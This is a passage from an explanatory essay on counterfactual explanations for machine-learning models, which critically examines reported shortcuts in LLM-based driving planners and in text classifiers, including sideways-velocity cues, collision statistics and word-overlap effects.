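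But recovering a known shortcut is easier than discovering an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading signals in image data and tested three kinds of explanation, including maps of the important parts of an image. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated that a model depended on a signal it did not use. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that such explanations do contain significant information about unknown signals. The two results are compatible because an explanation can contain information that a user fails to notice.

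Counterfactuals have an advantage over highlighting here, because if an edit survives refinement, the decision depends on it in that scene. It can't be a false alarm of the kind that Adebayo and colleagues found. Noticing the pattern can still be difficult. A count of changed tokens would quickly draw attention to vehicle type, but for the digit shortcut it would show that decimals change surprisingly often, and an auditor would then have to think to check the last digit. Cardiel and colleagues already knew the rule when they counted the revealing changes. They also planted rules without exceptions, whereas a shortcut that a model learns from real data is usually weaker and mixed with useful information.

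### The search for unknown shortcuts

Cardiel and colleagues next looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted, using the ordinary Llama3 planner's successful counterfactuals in which the new path led to a collision. In 33 of these, the decision changed from "keep lane" to a right lane change. In more than half of those 33, the tokens for the vehicle's own sideways velocity had changed.

They then read the 19 counterfactuals most similar to their originals. Sideways velocity, where negative values point to the right, ranged from −0.43 to 0 km/h in the originals and from −4.0 to −0.47 km/h in the edited versions. They concluded that the planner had learned to associate rightward velocity with a right lane change and prioritised this shortcut over physical safety.

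Many of these flips may have a less alarming explanation. The planner's output describes what the vehicle will do over the next four seconds, and in the training data a path counts as a lane change once it drifts more than 0.905 metres to the side. The table shows how far a vehicle drifts in four seconds at a constant sideways speed.

| Sideways speed | Drift in four seconds | Past 0.905 m |
|---|---|---|
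| 0.43 km/h (largest original value) | 0.48 m | no |
| 0.47 km/h (smallest edited value) | 0.52 m | no |
| 0.81 km/h | 0.905 m | at the limit |
| 1.5 km/h | 1.67 m | yes |
| 4.0 km/h (largest edited value) | 4.44 m | yes |

At 4.0 km/h, the vehicle would drift further than the average lane width of 3.75 metres, so "right lane change" correctly describes where it is heading. Real vehicles don't hold a constant sideways speed. The one in the first section's scene was moving right at 3.49 km/h and drifted 2.35 metres, which is less than the 3.88 metres this calculation gives but still well past the limit.

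The planner also learned from its training data to treat sideways velocity as evidence. Peng and colleagues labelled any sideways velocity above 1.5 km/h as a "notable feature" and trained the model to mention it before giving its decision. This training encouraged the planner to change its answer when the sideways velocity rises to 4.0.

At the lower end of the range, constant drift can't explain the flip, because a vehicle moving sideways at 0.47 km/h stays within the limit unless it speeds up. But a lane change starts slowly, so a small drift can be its first sign. The strength of that sign depends on how common lane changes are. Peng and colleagues made them very common in their sample by drawing equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane-keeping scenes, whereas the raw recordings contain 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles.

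Suppose a slight drift to the right is three times as common just before a right lane change as it is in ordinary lane keeping, and ignore left changes. With equal numbers of both kinds of scene, a vehicle drifting right has a 75% chance of being about to change lanes. With 50 lane-keeping scenes for every lane change, the chance is about 6%. A planner trained on the balanced sample may therefore react too readily to small drifts on a real road. Changing the mix of training scenes would correct this fault.

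### Whether the edited scenes show unsafe driving

The target decisions further weaken the safety interpretation. The target was always the manoeuvre the real driver made, which in these 33 scenes was a move to the right. The search added rightward motion, and this cue made the planner's answer match the recording.

The label "collision" also applies to 809 of the recorded paths, although presumably almost none of those drivers crashed, because on a real motorway other vehicles brake or make room. A planned path that "leads to a collision" may therefore be no more dangerous than what an ordinary driver did in the same place.

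The edited scenes can also be inconsistent, because the search can't edit the vehicle's track. At a sideways speed of 4.0 km/h, the vehicle would have moved about 0.44 metres to the side in the 0.4 seconds between positions, compared with less than 0.05 metres at the original speeds. The planner's input therefore describes a vehicle that has travelled almost straight for two seconds but is now moving sideways at walking pace. This is possible only if the vehicle swerved at the very last moment.

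The contradiction shows that the stated velocity can outweigh the track when the two disagree, but not how the planner would respond to a vehicle that had really been moving sideways for two seconds. A program could test this by recalculating the positions to match the new velocity and running the planner again. A change as small as −0.43 to −0.47 km/h would not create a noticeable conflict.

Cardiel and colleagues' conclusion still reflects a reasonable worry. A system that models other people's driving should predict that a drifting car will keep drifting, but a system that controls its own car should be able to stop a lane change when the gap closes. Treating a predictor as a planner removes this distinction and could create a loop in which a small accidental drift makes the planner choose a lane change, which produces more drift.

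One could test directly whether the planner ignores safety by fixing the sideways velocity at, say, −2 km/h and moving a truck in the right lane steadily closer. If the planner still chose the lane change with the truck alongside, the criticism would be justified. The 33 counterfactuals can't settle the question, because they come only from scenes in which the recorded human made the same supposedly dangerous move.

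Cardiel and colleagues found a second pattern in the eight collision cases where the decision changed from "keep lane" to a left lane change. Llama3 tended to choose the left lane when the car's own forward speed was above 97 km/h, possibly because drivers in the training data speed up to overtake. This association is also mostly sensible, but eight cases are too few to locate a threshold. Mistral also responded to forward speed in such cases, whereas Qwen2.5 responded to other items, such as the speed and distance of surrounding vehicles.

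### Retraining without the suspect information

If sideways velocity causes unsafe decisions, a planner that isn't given it should be safer. Cardiel and colleagues tested this by training Llama3 on two reduced versions of the scene descriptions, one without sideways velocity and acceleration and the other without any velocities or accelerations.

| Information removed | F1 | Forward error | Sideways error | Collisions | Share of 24,000 scenes |
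|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 753 | 3.1% |
| Sideways velocity and acceleration | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 736 | 3.1% |
| All velocity and acceleration | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 631 | 2.6% |

They report that removing these features improves safety, but the evidence for sideways motion is very weak. Collisions fell by 17, and two independent counts of this size would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time by chance alone. The scenes also aren't independent. Of the 24,000 test scenes, 16,000 show the moments before a lane change. The full dataset has only 5,600 complete lane changes in 60 recordings, and the scenes come from just 10 of those recordings, so many must show the same manoeuvre a second or so apart. A planner that handles one vehicle differently can therefore gain or lose several collisions at once.

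Results also vary from one training run to the next. In the table, removing the planner's information about sideways motion reduced its forward error from 0.68 to 0.48, for no obvious reason. If that drop is mostly luck, a difference of 17 collisions could easily be luck too. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary.

The experiment also left most of the suspect information in place. The description still contained the six past positions, and dividing the last sideways step by 0.4 seconds gives the sideways velocity. In the first section's scene, the step is 0.38 metres, which gives 3.42 km/h, close to the stated 3.49. Since the positions have two decimal places, the model can recover the velocity to within about 0.1 km/h. Removing the information would require removing the sideways coordinates from the track as well.

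Removing all velocities and accelerations had a larger effect. Collisions fell by 122, or 16%, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the forward error almost doubled and the planner classified manoeuvres less accurately. Poorer imitation may explain the fall in collisions. By this measure the recorded drivers had 809 "collisions", more than any of the three planners, so a model that imitates them less accurately could easily have fewer, for example by predicting fewer lane changes. Counting collisions for each type of manoeuvre would show whether the planner had become safer or only less accurate.

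### Sentiment words and word overlap

Pope and Fern looked for similar patterns in CLOSS's counterfactuals. In film reviews, CLOSS often changed one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the original label. They suggest that the classifier may rely on a few such words and ignore most of the text. When the classifier had mislabelled a review, a small edit often corrected the label, which can help a developer find the source of the mistake.

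Small edits are enough to flip the classifier's label, but that doesn't mean the other words have no effect. Suppose "best" adds 2 to the logit for a positive label and the rest of the review adds 1, for a total of 3. If "worse" subtracts 2, replacing "best" with "worse" brings the total to −1 and flips the label. The rest of the review still adds 1, but that is too little to offset "worse". Testing whether the classifier ignores the rest of the review would require changing that text while keeping "best".

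On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, CLOSS could usually turn "answers" into "does not answer" by changing a few words that the question and the passage shared. The opposite change was much harder, but CLOSS sometimes did so by introducing shared words. Pope and Fern conclude that the classifier relies heavily on word overlap.

Adding a word from the question to an irrelevant passage rarely turns the passage into an answer, so a classifier that accepts the edited passage is probably counting matching words. Removing a shared word gives weaker evidence. If a question asks about a bridge and CLOSS replaces "bridge" in the passage, the passage may really have stopped answering the question, and a good classifier would change its label too. A report that pooled flips in both directions would therefore hide the more informative cases.

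### When an implausible flip is still useful

Some of these counterfactuals could never occur as real inputs. They can still show which information a model uses, but an auditor who wants to predict how a planner will behave on the road needs scenes that can happen there.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used internal vectors that need not match any text. It studied ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, but "was" if she saw the boy, and the dog was falling. The researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads the grammatical structure of a sentence from BERT's internal vectors. They then used gradient descent to shift those vectors until the probe read the other structure, and passed the shifted vectors through BERT's remaining layers.

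In the version of BERT that fills in missing words, the shift changed the predicted word in a way that suggests the model uses grammar. A version trained to answer questions did not seem to use grammar, even though the probe could recover sentence structure from its vectors just as well. Real sentences could not have separated these two cases so cleanly, because changing a sentence's structure normally means changing its words too.

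CLOSS's non-words can be informative for a similar reason. If changing "loved" to "lovedoo" flips the label, the edit has acted almost like a deletion and shows that the positive label depended on "loved". In the driving scenes, a velocity that contradicts the track shows which of the two the planner relies on. A malformed speed such as "110:41 km/h" could occur in practice if the software that writes the descriptions has a bug.

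A strange input may flip the decision only because it is strange. A simple control is to put several equally odd values in the same place. If "110:41" produces a lane change but "110;41" and "110!41" do not, the flip is weak evidence about the effect of speed. If every malformed speed produces the same lane change, the planner probably needed a readable speed to stay in its lane. An auditor should also check that the planned path agrees with the new digit, because the two did not always agree in Mistral and Qwen2.5.

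### Pooling the results

Counting edits across many counterfactuals turns explanations of single decisions into a claim about the whole model, but the count depends on which counterfactuals are included. The Llama3 test set has 50 scenes in which the decision had to change from "keep lane" to a right lane change, and the histogram covers only the 33 with a successful counterfactual and a collision. The planner may rely on different information in the other 17. Some of the 33 may also show the same vehicle at different moments, which would make the pattern look more general than it is.

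The counts also depend on how the search works. DRIV-EX can't edit the track, so the track can never appear in the histogram, however much the planner relies on it. Among the items it can edit, the search favours tokens with close neighbours in embedding space and changes that the fluency model accepts. An item that changes often may therefore be important to the planner, easy to edit, or both. The planted shortcuts show that the counts do respond to what the planner has learned, and refinement makes the counts more informative by removing edits that the flip didn't need. After refinement, Cardiel and colleagues had 34 collision cases for right lane changes in Llama3, 17 in Mistral and 15 in Qwen2.5. Sideways velocity was prominent in all three, but Mistral also responded to the positions of surrounding vehicles, and Qwen2.5 to their speeds and distances.

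Such counts are possible because every driving scene has the same items in the same order. Cardiel and colleagues warn that their way of combining results may not carry over to free text. The twelfth word of one film review is unrelated to the twelfth word of another, so researchers have to sort the edits into categories before counting them. Pope and Fern sorted theirs by part of speech and found that CLOSS changed adjectives more often when it made negative reviews positive than when it did the reverse, and that it changed nouns more often when it made a passage stop answering a question.

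The choice of categories limits what anyone can discover. A table of nouns and adjectives can't show that a classifier counts words shared by the question and the passage, because shared words can be nouns or adjectives. Pope and Fern noticed the overlap by reading examples. An auditor with thousands of counterfactuals would have to think of the pattern before writing a program to count it. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difficulty with unknown signals.
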